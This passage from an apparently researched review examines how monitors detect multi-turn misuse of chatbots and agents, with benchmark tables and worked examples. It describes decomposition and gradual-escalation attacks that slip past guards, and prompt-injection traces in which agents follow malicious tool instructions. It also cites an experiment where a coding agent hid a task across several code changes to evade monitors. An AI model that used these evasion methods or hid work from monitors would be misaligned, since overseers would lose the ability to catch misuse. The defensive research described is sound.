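In a harder test, an automated attacker targeted TurnGate live and could adapt to each reply or block. It succeeded 26% of the time with one round of attempts and just under 68% with five. With five rounds, it succeeded about 77% of the time against the strongest alternative that Shen and colleagues discuss, and Qwen3Guard gave little more protection than no defence. TurnGate slows an attack, but this attacker usually succeeded if it could keep trying.

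The team also trained TurnGate on one subject and tested it on the other:

| Trained on | Tested on | Harmful missed | Harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | 20.8% | 7.1% |
| Chemistry | Cybersecurity | 50.3% | 13.7% |
| Chemistry | Chemistry | 11.8% | 2.6% |
| Cybersecurity | Chemistry | 41.2% | 26.1% |

TurnGate still scored better overall on the unfamiliar subject than the monitors in the comparison that had no special training. Misses more than doubled in cybersecurity and more than tripled in chemistry, though Shen and colleagues call the loss in performance moderate. In chemistry, the monitor trained on the other subject also blocked ten times as many harmless dialogues. An operator who wants to stop fraud or harassment will therefore probably need training data on those subjects.

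The versions that specialise in one subject blocked fewer harmless dialogues than the version trained on both, but this isn't reliable evidence that covering more subjects reduces accuracy. One of the GPT-5.2 monitors, which had no training on either subject, passed 80.8% of harmless dialogues in cybersecurity and 89.4% in chemistry, but only 75.2% in the main test. Any mixture of the two subjects would give a figure between the first two, so the main test must have differed in some other way.

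TurnGate also helped somewhat against attacks from other collections. With five rounds of attempts, it reduced the attacks' success rate in 10 of 12 categories of harm. The largest reductions were 45% for illegal goods and 40% for physical harm, according to Shen and colleagues' project page. It made no difference for economic harm or for malware and hacking, even though half of its training data concerned cybersecurity. It also worked when the chatbot was Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of GPT-5.2, but it helped less against a different automated attacker.

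### Whether the replies or the training made the difference

Shen and colleagues conclude that reading the replies helps a monitor tell harmful conversations from harmless ones. Their results show that TurnGate works better than the guard models. But Llama Guard 3 also received the earlier turns and the draft reply, and it still missed 99.8% of the harmful dialogues, so its failure can't come from reading one turn at a time.

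Some of that failure comes from the dialogues. A technical answer that supplies one missing piece may fit none of Llama Guard's harm categories. The guard's performance also varies greatly with the test. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* reports results for a smaller version of Llama Guard 3 using AUROC, the chance that a guard gives a randomly chosen harmful conversation a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The small Llama Guard scored almost 1 on synthetic conversations but only 0.695 on ones that people had written. A small Qwen3Guard scored almost 1 on the synthetic set and 0.997 on the human-written one. Neither model had extra training for these tests. An operator can't assume from one result that a guard will perform similarly on other conversations.

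Among the general-purpose models, GPT-5.2 missed 78.7% of harmful dialogues when it read both requests and replies, and 41.2% when it read only the requests. It also blocked more harmless dialogues when it read only the requests, so the miss rates alone don't show that replies make a monitor worse. The fair comparison is the gap between recall and false-positive rate. The table counts a dialogue as stopped if the monitor blocked it either at the turn where it became harmful or earlier.

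| Monitor | What it reads | Harmful stopped | Harmless blocked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Requests and replies | 21.3% | 17.4% | 3.9 points |
| GPT-5.2 | Requests only | 58.8% | 35.2% | 23.6 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Requests and replies | 28.1% | 19.1% | 9.0 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Requests only | 53.2% | 29.8% | 23.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | Requests and replies | 29.2% | 24.7% | 4.5 points |
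| Qwen3-4B | Requests only | 16.9% | 10.2% | 6.7 points |
| TurnGate | Requests and replies | 82.3% | 16.6% | 65.7 points |

All three untrained models had a larger gap when they were not given the replies. A monitor can always ignore the replies, so including them can't reduce the best possible gap. The models must have used the replies poorly, probably because of the question they had to answer.

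The monitors that read both requests and replies classified whether the current exchange produced harmful content. The monitors that read only the requests estimated the probability that the requests together were leading towards a harmful objective, and blocked if it was above one half. The second question suits these dialogues much better, because each exchange can look acceptable by itself. Since both the question and the text changed, the comparison can't show what the replies contributed. A fair test would use the second question with GPT-5.2, both with and without the replies.

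Another GPT-5.2 monitor first described the user's intention and then judged whether it was harmful. Its gap was about 13 points, between those of the other two. According to the paper's main text, this monitor did not read the replies, but the prompt in the appendix includes earlier replies, so this monitor's result doesn't settle the question either.

The effect of training is much clearer. The untrained Qwen3-4B monitor and TurnGate started from the same model and received the same text and question, yet training raised the gap from 4.5 to 65.7 points. A lower threshold can't explain this, because TurnGate missed fewer harmful dialogues and blocked fewer harmless ones.

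Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, also found that giving a guard the whole conversation helps less than one might hope. In their tests, seven kinds of multi-turn attack on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 74.9% of the time on average. When they added Llama Guard 3, gave it the whole conversation and told it to weigh the user's cumulative intent, the attacks still succeeded 55.1% of the time.

They then trained the chatbot itself to list signs of manipulation in the conversation before each answer, score an innocent and a hostile reading of the user's intent, and decide whether to answer fully, answer with limits or decline. This reduced the attack success rate to 14.5%. The trained model still fully answered 93.3% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, about as many as before. Attacks succeeded 37.5% and 44.4% of the time against two other trained defences that did not reason about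 the conversation in this way, so the benefit depends on what the chatbot is trained to do.

Shen and colleagues did not retrain TurnGate on the requests alone, which would have isolated the value of the replies. The closest substitute is *Defensive M2S*, a small study in which Kim (2026) trained three guard models on either full conversations or only the user's messages. Kim aimed to reduce cost, and leaving out the replies cut the text by about 94%. The table shows the share of attacks each guard detected on the main benchmark, averaged over three training runs.

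| Guard model | Full conversation | User's messages as a bulleted list | User's messages as a numbered list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% |
| Nemotron | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% |

Two of the guards did worse without the replies. Qwen3Guard did much better with a bulleted list and much worse with a numbered one, although both contained the same messages. Such a large effect from formatting suggests that the training was unstable. Kim used only 779 conversations, and Nemotron's result with the bulleted list ranged from 42.6% to 90.1% across runs. The main benchmark also has no false-positive rates, so a guard could have scored high by flagging almost everything. The study gives some reason to keep the replies, but it can't show how much they would add to a monitor like TurnGate.

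Graph-COM, the research group behind TurnGate, has published the dataset and a version of the model, so other researchers could train a version that reads only the user's requests. It might still recognise many harmful conversations, as GPT-5.2 did. It would probably be worse at finding the exact turn, because conversations with the same requests can reach closure at different turns depending on what the chatbot writes.

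## Tracking suspicion across a conversation and beyond it

TurnGate needed thousands of labelled dialogues to learn when to block. An operator can also ask an ordinary language model to rate how suspicious the conversation so far looks, and block once the score reaches a threshold. This is a simple stateful monitor, which carries information from earlier turns into its next decision. It can score "expand the second section" low after a newsletter and high after a letter that asks for passwords.

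### What a monitor keeps and when it scores

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Yueh-Han Chen, Nitish Joshi and colleagues, 2025) proposed such a monitor to catch decomposition, in which a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless. At each step, a language model reads the user's prompts so far and estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal. The monitor halts the conversation once this probability crosses a threshold. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), the 2025 paper compared ten monitor models. Small models given worked examples or prompted to reason step by step did better than dedicated reasoning models, at a fraction of the cost.

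Pramod and his co-authors, who work at Oxford, describe a monitor by three choices. Its view is the part of the conversation it reads, its cadence is the set of messages at which it gives a score, and its scoring function turns what it reads into a number, in their tests from 1 to 10. The operator then sets a threshold:

first flag = the smallest t in C for which σₜ ≥ θ

Here C is the cadence, σₜ is the score at message t, and θ is the threshold. If no score reaches θ, the monitor never flags the conversation.

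When the monitor scores messages affects what evidence it can use. If it scores user messages, it can use the earlier draft to flag the fraudster's "make it sound more official" before the chatbot answers. If it scores only the assistant's messages, it has to wait for the new text, but it can then judge that text too.

A monitor's view of the conversation matters just as much for elaboration requests. The 2025 monitor reads the user's prompts but not the assistant's replies, so it wouldn't see a draft the assistant had written. Other monitors read the whole transcript, or use one model call to pick out suspicious quotes and another to judge them.

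Giving a monitor more history doesn't guarantee a better decision. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Hills, Caspary and Stickland in which a coding agent spread a hidden task over several proposed code changes. Monitors that were only shown more history missed the task. The only monitor that caught it tracked how suspicious steps built up.

### A benchmark that measures when a monitor flags

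The 2025 team's test counted a flag as correct if it came at or before the request that made the harmful goal achievable, so a monitor that flagged the first request got full credit. Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark that also penalises flags that come too early.

The dataset contains about 6,200 traces, which are transcripts of an agent working with a user and software tools. In 1,165 of them, a user makes a series of small requests, and half of these series lead to a harmful goal. A harder set of 582 traces mixes unrelated harmless requests into the harmful series. Another 1,644 copy a harmful trace up to a point, where the agent refuses to continue. The remaining 2,828 involve prompt injection, in which a malicious instruction reaches the agent through a tool, for example in an email it opens.

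Each harmful trace has a harm window, which runs from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until it carries out the harmful goal. In one 72-message trace, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. At message 67 it commits to passing on the stolen data, and at message 68 it does so. The harm window is therefore messages 25 to 68, and a monitor's detection counts only if its first flag falls within that window.

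This definition suits agents better than chatbots that only write text. Drafting the phishing email is labeled as preparation, so a flag at message 14 counts as too early. But for an operator worried about the forged bank letter, the draft is the harmful product, so message 14 would be a good time to flag.

The data are mostly synthetic. The user requests come from the 2025 team's dataset, but Gemma 4, an open model from Google, wrote all the agent's messages in these traces and invented the tools' results. Claude Opus 5 labelled the message containing the first harmful commitment. A model from another developer relabelled 40 traces and chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of them, so some flags near the edge of a window may be misclassified.

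### How much the history helped

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations, of which 14 were general-purpose models with different instructions and 3 were guard models. The table shows results for five configurations that used Gemma 4 as the monitor, on traces in which the user split up a harmful goal. AUC, also called AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The percentages are shares of the harmful traces, at thresholds meant to flag no more than 10% of harmless ones.

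| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Flagged at any point | First flag in the harm window, best threshold | First flag in the harm window, threshold set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's current message | 0.904 | 78% | 33% | 33% |
| User and tool messages so far; overall intent | 0.945 | 94% | 14% | 3% |
| Whole history; overall intent | 0.960 | 96% | 17% | 4% |
| Whole history; the assistant's latest action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% | 21% |
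| Quotes selected from the history | 0.953 | 93% | 50% | 38% |

Reading the history helped monitors detect harmful traces. The monitor that read the history and judged overall intent missed 4% of the harmful traces, while the monitor that read only the current message missed 22%. The history monitor also had the higher AUC on all nine models that ran both versions. A 2-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.941 with the history, while a related 27-billion-parameter model scored 0.930 without it, so a small monitor may be enough.

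The message-only monitor reads what the assistant writes and ignores the user's request, so it isn't a per-turn intent filter. Agents often say what they are about to do, which may explain how it reached 0.904 from one message. None of the configurations read only the latest user message, so the benchmark can't show how much worse a per-turn intent filter would have done.

Step-by-step reasoning made the monitor's output much longer, with little or no benefit. On Gemma 4, it multiplied output by 49 to 80 and raised AUC by 0.013 to 0.036, depending on the instructions. On Qwen3.6, it multiplied output by 38 to 113 and slightly lowered AUC every time. All four Gemma 4 versions that used worked examples gave the top score to at least 10% of harmless traces, and one gave it to 31%, so none could meet the 10% limit on false positives.

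Even the monitors that met this limit would flag far too much ordinary traffic. If 100 cases in a million were harmful, as in the earlier example, only about one flag in a thousand would be correct.

Raising the threshold may not solve this, because a monitor can't separate conversations that it gives the same top score. Pramod and colleagues examined three Gemma monitors on two kinds of threat. In five of the six combinations, no threshold brought the false-positive rate down to 2% while still flagging anything. The false-positive rate could be lower for everyday chats than for these agent tasks, but an operator would have to measure it. A score from such a monitor is better suited to triggering a closer check than to ending a conversation.

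### Why the first flag often came early

The monitor that judged overall intent from the whole history flagged 96% of harmful traces, but at best it flagged only 17% within the window. These figures may come from different thresholds, because Pramod and colleagues chose the best threshold for each measure separately. An operator has to choose one threshold before knowing the results. When the threshold was set in advance on other harmless traces, this monitor flagged 89% of harmful traces too early, 4% within the window and 1% too late, and never flagged the other 6%.

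The threshold also affects which monitor looks best. With thresholds chosen on the test data, the monitor that judged the latest action in light of the whole history had better timing than the one that read a single message. But when the team repeated the test with 500 random choices of calibration data, the message-only monitor put its first flag in the window 33% of the time on average, compared with 26% for the history monitor that judged actions. The monitor that used quotes did best, at 36%.

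Many flags were early because the intent monitor scored user messages as well as the agent's. It often flagged a harmful request one message before the agent agreed to it, but the window starts with the agent's message, so those flags didn't count as in-window. When the team used only the scores on the agent's messages, the intent monitor's best in-window share rose from 17% to 41%, almost as high as the action monitor's.

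The team also checked 21 of the remaining early flags from three monitors. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or a forged document, two were on steps that were already harmful, and one had no basis in the conversation. Many of these flags would be useful in a product that drafts text, so the in-window figures probably understate how well such monitors would work there.

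Mixing harmless requests into the harmful series lowered the Gemma monitors' recall by only 1 to 5 percentage points and changed AUC by at most 0.012. The extra requests may be easy for a language model to ignore when the whole series is in one conversation.

Llama Guard 4 also did well in this test, with an AUC of 0.913 and a recall of 83%. Its predecessor, Llama Guard 3, missed nearly every harmful dialogue in TurnGate's test. The two tests used different kinds of conversations as well as different versions of the model. The agent traces contain openly harmful actions, while TurnGate's dialogues often end with a technical answer that looks acceptable on its own. The high scores here may not carry over to a chatbot that is asked for "more detail".

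### Judging what the assistant does with harmful text

A monitor that judges the whole conversation can flag harmless behaviour because the conversation contains harmful text. In the prompt-injection traces, every agent received a malicious instruction through a tool. The agents followed it in the harmful traces, but in the harmless ones they ignored it and finished the user's task. The history monitor that judged overall intent had an AUC of 0.521, close to chance, because it gave the top score to 63% of the harmless traces. The same model had an AUC of 0.985 when it judged the assistant's latest action instead.

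An instruction to judge the new action in light of the history should also reduce false alarms when harmful text is used harmlessly, as in the leaflet that quotes a phishing message. It helps less with the bank letter, where the assistant's action may be the same for both users.

Refusals posed a similar problem. Pramod and colleagues took 548 harmful traces and replaced the agent's first harmful step with a refusal, so the agent never did anything harmful. The intent monitor still flagged 96% of these traces. Most flags came before the refusal, but in 8% of traces the first flag was on the refusal message. When the agent explained that the requests looked like fraud, the monitor apparently treated the explanation as evidence of fraud. It gave these messages an average score of 9.3 out of 10.

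The action monitor flagged 47% of the refused traces, and the message-only monitor flagged 28%. The flags came from earlier steps, which count as harmless preparation under the labels, and not from the refusals themselves.

Whether these flags are mistakes depends on what the operator wants to know. They are useful to an operator that logs harmful intent even when the agent refuses. But blocking the conversation prevents no harm, since the agent was about to refuse anyway, and sending it to human review takes reviewers' time away from cases where the agent would have complied.

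### Measuring the shape of a conversation

Some researchers try to detect attacks without asking a language model to judge the conversation. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) treats a conversation as a path. It converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers used as coordinates. Messages with similar wording or meaning end up close together.

The method then measures the shape of the path, including how far the conversation moves, how fast it changes and whether it returns to earlier ground. One feature is directness:

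directness = distance from the first message to the last ÷ total length of the path

A conversation that moves steadily towards a new subject scores close to 1, and one that wanders back to where it began scores close to 0. A simple classifier uses these measurements to predict whether an attack will succeed.

On 7,525 automated attacks against four models, the classifier had an AUC of 0.99, but nearly all of this came from the length of the conversation. Failed attacks usually continued to the eight-turn limit, while successful ones stopped when they succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average. A monitor can't rely on this difference during a conversation because it doesn't yet know how long the conversation will last.

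Ozmen and Majumdar then compared only conversations that had reached six turns, using the first six. AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. To estimate how much length had contributed, they converted each AUC into a measure of separation:

separation = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on a normal curve. An AUC of 0.991 gives a separation of about 3.35, and 0.70 gives 0.74. If length and shape contribute independently, their squared separations add up. Length then accounts for (3.35² − 0.74²) ÷ 3.35², or about 95% of the total. The exact share depends on those assumptions, but the drop in AUC is large either way.

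The classifier had an AUC of 0.61 with only the first two turns, so some signal was available early. Llama Guard 4 had an AUC of 0.57 with all six turns and 0.49 with four. An AUC of 0.61 is too low for blocking, but an operator could combine the classifier's output with other evidence.

All the conversations in this study were attacks, so the results can't show how often the method would flag an ordinary user. People who edit a report also stay on one subject and ask for more and more detail, and their conversations may have much the same shape as a successful attack. The study used only one attack strategy, so the shape could be specific to that strategy.

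### Reading the model's internal reaction

Sheta and Masoudi (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, and two co-authors tested a detector that looks inside the chatbot. It uses an earlier method called GradSafe, which adds a word of agreement, "Sure", after the user's text. It then computes the gradient, a list showing how each of the model's internal weights would have to change to make that answer more likely. For harmful prompts, these lists tend to point in a similar direction:

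score = cos(gradient for this text, average gradient for known harmful prompts)

The cosine is higher when the two lists point in more similar directions. Customers who rent a closed model can't do this calculation because it requires access to the model's weights.

To apply the method to conversations, the team scored overlapping groups of consecutive user messages and kept the highest score. They left out the assistant's replies because they wanted to stop an attack before the model answered. They tested groups of different sizes on 537 attack conversations written by people.

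The result depended heavily on the choice of harmless conversations. With groups of three messages, AUC was 0.98 against 183 synthetic harmless chats but 0.76 against 2,000 real ones from WildChat, matched to the attacks in length. A threshold that flagged 9% of the synthetic chats flagged 91% of the real ones. The WildChat sample included some attempted attacks, so a few of these flags may have been correct, but an operator who had tested only on synthetic chats would have blocked most of its users' chats.

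More context also made the detector worse on its main test model, Llama 3.1. The table shows AUC against the real chats.

| User messages scored together | Human-written attacks, Llama 3.1 | Successful gradual attacks, Llama 3.1 | Human-written attacks, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

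Sheta and Masoudi attribute the decline on Llama to dilution. When the text contains several harmless messages and one harmful one, the harmless ones pull the gradient away from the harmful direction. Even in conversations with seven or more user messages, scoring one message at a time reached 0.86, compared with 0.74 for scoring them all together. On Qwen2.5, however, all scores were close to chance and using the whole history worked slightly better, so an operator would have to test the method separately on each model.

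The detector failed on 149 successful attacks that escalated gradually. With groups of two or more messages, it usually gave these attacks lower scores than ordinary chats. The user messages were neutral and formal, and the harmful material tended to appear in the model's replies, which the detector never read. Harmful elaboration requests follow the same pattern, so this method seems poorly suited to them. None of the three simple repairs tried, including subtracting the effect of earlier context, improved the results.

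This study and *PsychoPass* both used the conversation's history and initially produced scores close to 1. Those scores fell when the comparison used real harmless chats or conversations of equal length. The language-model monitors in the Oxford benchmark have not yet been tested in a similar way on real traffic.

### Harm spread over several chats

All these monitors lose the earlier evidence if the user opens a new chat. The fraudster could ask for the bank letter in one conversation and for an email to go with it in another. To connect the two requests, a monitor has to keep information about the user's account.

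Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues describe a case from an OpenAI threat report in which people used language models to apply for jobs under false identities. The models helped with cover letters and interview answers, which are everyday drafting tasks. The evidence of fraud came from combining many requests.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a monitor could find such patterns. An automated system split harmful and harmless questions about biology and computer security into smaller, harmless-looking ones. The harmful questions were chosen because well-protected models refused them, while the harmless ones covered similar subjects but normally got an answer. Llama Guard 3, reading one prompt at a time, had an AUC of 0.60 on the split questions. Training it on examples from the same source raised this to 0.76.

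They then moved from judging prompts to judging users. The simplest method is to read an account's most recent messages, but on a busy account, newer messages can push older evidence out of view. If a user has sent 400 messages and one in 50 is harmful, the last 100 contain only about two of the eight harmful ones.

Brown and colleagues' monitor therefore keeps a buffer of up to 30 messages from the account's history with the highest individual scores. When the user sends a new message, a second classifier checks whether the messages in the buffer form a harmful pattern. If it flags the account, the provider refuses further requests. All eight harmful messages could fit in the buffer if they score higher than most of the harmless ones.

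With Llama-3-70B as the second classifier, AUC rose from 0.71 when classifying single prompts to 0.86 when classifying users. With the specially trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The larger model was apparently better at finding connections between messages. But every classifier tested still had a sharply higher false-positive rate when harmful messages made up a small share of an account's traffic.

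The harmless users in this experiment asked only technical questions similar to the harmful ones, so the false-positive rate might be lower for people who mostly edit letters. But harmful letters could be harder to detect, since a fraudster's messages may differ less from an employee's than the harmful technical questions did from the harmless ones.

The buffer selects messages by scoring each prompt separately, so an elaboration request such as "expand the second section" would probably score too low to enter it. The monitor could then lose the turn that completed the harmful document. Scoring each request together with its reply would address this but would require storing more text. The account monitor would then look for patterns among exchanges that a classifier had already rated somewhat suspicious.

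### Accounts and identities

An account-level monitor works only if the provider can tell which conversations belong to the same person. Someone with several accounts can spread the evidence across them. Brown and colleagues point out that new accounts take effort to create and may require separate payment details, and that switching between accounts can look unusual. Providers could make using several accounts harder still with stronger identity checks, such as those banks use.

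Account-level enforcement has helped in practice. Brown and colleagues cite Anthropic's November 2025 report on a cyber-espionage campaign whose operators split intrusions into requests that each seemed plausible in isolation. Anthropic identified and banned the accounts. The case shows that a provider can link such requests and act on them, but not how many other campaigns went unnoticed.

A provider can also look for patterns across many users. Anthropic's Clio system groups similar conversation snippets from large numbers of chats, which could reveal a coordinated campaign that would not be visible in any single account. Brown and colleagues note that Clio's developers had published no figures on how well it detects abuse.

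### Combining answers outside the system

A user can combine harmless chatbot replies on his own computer, where no monitor reads the result. Glukhov and colleagues argued in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that this limits any filter based on meaning. As Pramod and colleagues summarise the argument, an attacker can rebuild a forbidden answer from permitted pieces, so no general procedure can correctly decide which outputs to censor. Glukhov and colleagues concluded that providers should treat filtering as a security problem and try to limit what an attacker can achieve, instead of expecting a classifier to solve it.

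The fraudster could use this method without much skill. He could ask for an honest notice about a change to bank accounts, have the chatbot expand and polish it, and add the request for passwords himself. Each reply and the conversation as a whole would be harmless, so even a monitor that judged every exchange perfectly would have nothing to flag.

How much this matters depends on what the chatbot contributes. Brown and colleagues measure the contribution as uplift:

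uplift = harmful tasks completed with the strong model's help − harmful tasks completed with a weaker model alone

Both terms are shares of the same set of tasks. If the fraudster could have written an equally convincing letter without the chatbot, the uplift is small, and blocking him would prevent little harm. The uplift is larger if he doesn't write the customers' language well or needs hundreds of different versions.

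On technical subjects, splitting a harmful request into smaller questions can help an attacker substantially. When Brown and colleagues put 50 harmful biology questions directly to GPT-5, it answered only about 1% correctly because it refused most of them. An automated attacker that combined GPT-5's answers to smaller questions got about half right. The questions were multiple choice, so guesses account for part of that score, and choosing the right option is easier than carrying out a dangerous procedure.

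The argument from combination therefore shows that no filter can be perfect, but filters can still be useful. A provider can withhold the pieces that are hardest to get elsewhere, as Anthropic's weapons classifiers try to do. The provider can also make the attacker do more of the work. Neither measure helps much when the missing piece is one sentence that anyone could write, as in the bank letter.

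### The privacy cost

Monitoring for misuse means watching everyone who uses the product. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and warn that false positives can interrupt people or send their conversations to human reviewers. Their refusal tests show that false positives can occur even when the assistant gave no harmful help.

Tracking a user across conversations is more intrusive because the provider has to keep messages after a chat ends and link them to a stable identity. Brown and colleagues' buffer holds only 30 messages per account, but they are the ones that look most dangerous. For an honest user, these may include questions about an overdose, an abusive partner or a murder in a novel. Stronger identity checks would mean collecting more personal data from everyone, including people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

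A false alarm also harms the user more at this level, because this monitor blocks everything the user asks afterwards rather than a single request. For a service with a billion users, a false-positive rate of 0.01% per account would wrongly cut off 100,000 people.

An operator could reduce the damage by responding to a flag with closer checks of new replies instead of closing the account. It could also delete old messages after a fixed time, though a patient attacker could then wait for them to be deleted. Keeping the scores but not the text would protect privacy better, but the second classifier could no longer read the messages together. In Brown and colleagues' test, reading them together let it find patterns that single prompts didn't show.

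## Checking a written policy at every step

A policy check tests a request, a draft reply or an action against written rules, and the most thorough version does so at every turn. A written rule can be more definite than a suspicion score, for which the operator has to choose a threshold. For example, an operator can apply the rule "Do not write a notice in a bank's name that asks for a password" without estimating how likely the user is to be a fraudster, because the rule is about the text.

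### Three ways to check the same notice

A full check would run after the model drafts its reply and before the user receives it. It would compare the rules with the request, the draft, any instruction the model would send to a tool, and the whole document with the new text in place. Including the document matters most for elaboration requests, because the replies are often fragments.

If the draft breaks no rule, the system passes it. If only part of the draft breaks a rule, the system can remove or replace that part. If the verdict depends on a missing fact, the system can ask the user or look it up. It blocks the reply only when no version would comply. Each of the published systems described below does only part of this.

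Two cheaper designs leave something out. One checks only the final document, and the other checks each edit by itself. Suppose the operator's rule is that a notice in a bank's name may not send customers to an outside website to enter their login details. The fraudster's notice might then develop like this:

| Turn | What the reply adds | Check of each edit alone | Check of the final document alone | Full check at every turn |
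|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A general notice about account changes | Passes | Hasn't run yet | Passes |
| 2 | A paragraph asking customers to sign in and confirm their details | Passes | Hasn't run yet | Passes |
| 3 | The web address of an outside site | Passes | Hasn't run yet | Narrows the reply by leaving out the address |
| 4 | More official wording | Passes | Blocks | Passes the notice without the address |

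The edit-only check never reads the sign-in request and the web address together, so it has no evidence that the notice breaks the rule. The final check reads them together, but by then the fraudster has had a usable notice since turn 3. A chat also has no marked end, so he could copy the text after turn 3 and close the window, and the final check would never run. A final check works better in products with a clear last step, such as sending an e-mail or publishing a page.

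The employee's notice sends customers to the bank's own website, so it should pass all three checks. But the system can't rely on the user to identify the bank's site. It would need a list of the bank's web addresses or some other record that the user can't change.

Even the full check can't distinguish the two users if they both leave a blank where the address should go, because their requests, drafts and documents could then be identical. The operator could require a verified business account before the chatbot writes any notice in a bank's name. That would add evidence from outside the conversation, but it would also turn away employees who use a personal account.

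### Why the history has to be part of the check

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, give a proof of what a guard loses when it checks a single step without the history. They study customer-service agents, which can change bookings or issue refunds by calling software tools. Let A be the call the agent wants to make, and let p be the probability that the call complies with company policy, given both the call and everything that came before it. A guard that reads only A gives the call a score between 0 and 1. The lowest average squared error it can achieve is:

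E[p × (1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)]

Here E is an average over all calls. The first term is the uncertainty that remains even when the guard can read the full history. The second term measures how much p varies between histories that lead to the same call, which a guard can't reduce without reading the history.

Suppose an airline's policy requires the customer to confirm a booking, and half of all identical booking calls follow a confirmation. A guard that sees the history can check for the confirmation, so p, the probability that the call complies, is always 1 or 0 and the error can be zero. If the guard sees only the call, its best score is 0.5 every time, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. If it has to answer yes or no, it will be wrong about either the confirmed calls or the unconfirmed ones.

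The same argument applies to a check that sees only the edit, where the new paragraph corresponds to the call and the rest of the document to the history. A larger model can't overcome this limit, just as it can't overcome the total variation limit on single messages. The limit also affects a large share of real rules. In the airline policy that Kang and colleagues examined, 29 of 43 requirements depended on the dialogue or on the results of earlier tool calls.

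### A verifier that reads the conversation

PolicyGuard places a second language model, the verifier, between the agent and its tools. When the agent tries to change a record, the verifier receives the proposed call, the full conversation, the company policy, and a checklist for that tool, which another language model generated from the policy. The verifier marks each requirement as met or not met and passes or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it also sends the agent one to three sentences explaining what is missing. The agent can then get the customer's confirmation, for example, and try again.

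The team tested this on 50 airline tasks, running each one four times. The agent should refuse the customer's request in 24 tasks and make a change after following the required steps in the other 26. The table shows the share of tasks the agent got right all four times. ToolGuard, an earlier system, checks each call with program code and doesn't read the dialogue.

| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
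|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

With PolicyGuard, all three agents got every refusal task right in all four runs, and none did worse on the tasks that required a change. The evidence for an improvement is good for the three agents together but weaker for each one separately, since 6 percentage points is only three tasks. In retail and telecom, which have 114 tasks each, the gain was one task.

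In a further experiment, the team took a version without the checklist and removed the dialogue from the verifier's input. The agent's success rate on runs that required a change fell from 26% to zero across 104 runs. Results on the refusal tasks improved slightly, from 95.8% to 99.0%, presumably because a verifier that can't find any confirmation blocks almost everything. An operator who tested only on harmful requests would have preferred the version without the dialogue.

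PolicyGuard runs only when the agent tries to change a record. As Kang and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't check what the agent tells the customer, so an agent could promise a refund that the policy forbids. A chatbot that drafts letters writes them in its replies, so a guard on tool calls alone would check nothing. An operator could run the same verifier on every reply, but would have to pay for many more checks.

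### Rules in code and rules in context

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested adapted versions of both guards against users who try to talk a retail agent into something its policy prohibits. The benchmark has 17 scenarios, each paired with at least one similar request that the policy allows. A language model plays the customer, who doesn't know the policy and adapts to the agent's replies.

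Their Tool-Guard is a set of hand-written program rules. It checks the details of a proposed call against the store's database and earlier tool results, and always gives the same verdict for the same input. Before the main test, the team replayed 116 legitimate tool calls, and the guard blocked none of them. It also blocked 21 of 23 prohibited calls. The two it passed break a rule only because of something in the dialogue:

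- The agent wants to send a password-reset link to an address that the store has on file and has verified, so the call looks correct. But the customer has said that she can no longer open that inbox, and the policy sends such cases to a manual recovery process.
- The agent wants to refund a purchase without a return, and the details match a refund that the store has already approved. The dialogue shows whether the customer is asking for that approved outcome or just wants the money while keeping the item.

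Policy-Guard is a language model from the same family as the agent. It reads the policy, the dialogue, the tool results and a hand-written checklist, so it has the evidence for both of these cases. The table gives averages or totals across six agents. An agent fails an attack if it does something prohibited, or if it doesn't complete the legitimate alternative that the customer eventually accepts.

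| Measure | No guard | Tool-Guard | Policy-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that ended in failure | 39.3% | 30.9% | 29.9% |
| Attacks that led to a prohibited call or change | 17.3% | 8.4% | 6.6% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 92.7% | 95.6% | 85.9% |
| Legitimate tasks in which the guard blocked an authorised call and never approved it | – | 0% | 8.1% |
| Conversations that ended correctly after a block | – | 91.7% | 64.6% |
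| Extra model calls per conversation | – | 0 | 0.91 |

Hashemi Rad and colleagues emphasise that the agent still failed in about three in ten attacks. But the guards cut prohibited actions by half or more. In the other failures, which account for 22 or 23 percentage points, the agent did nothing prohibited but left the legitimate request unfinished, and neither guard reduced those. The second row is therefore more encouraging than the first for an operator who mainly wants to prevent harm.

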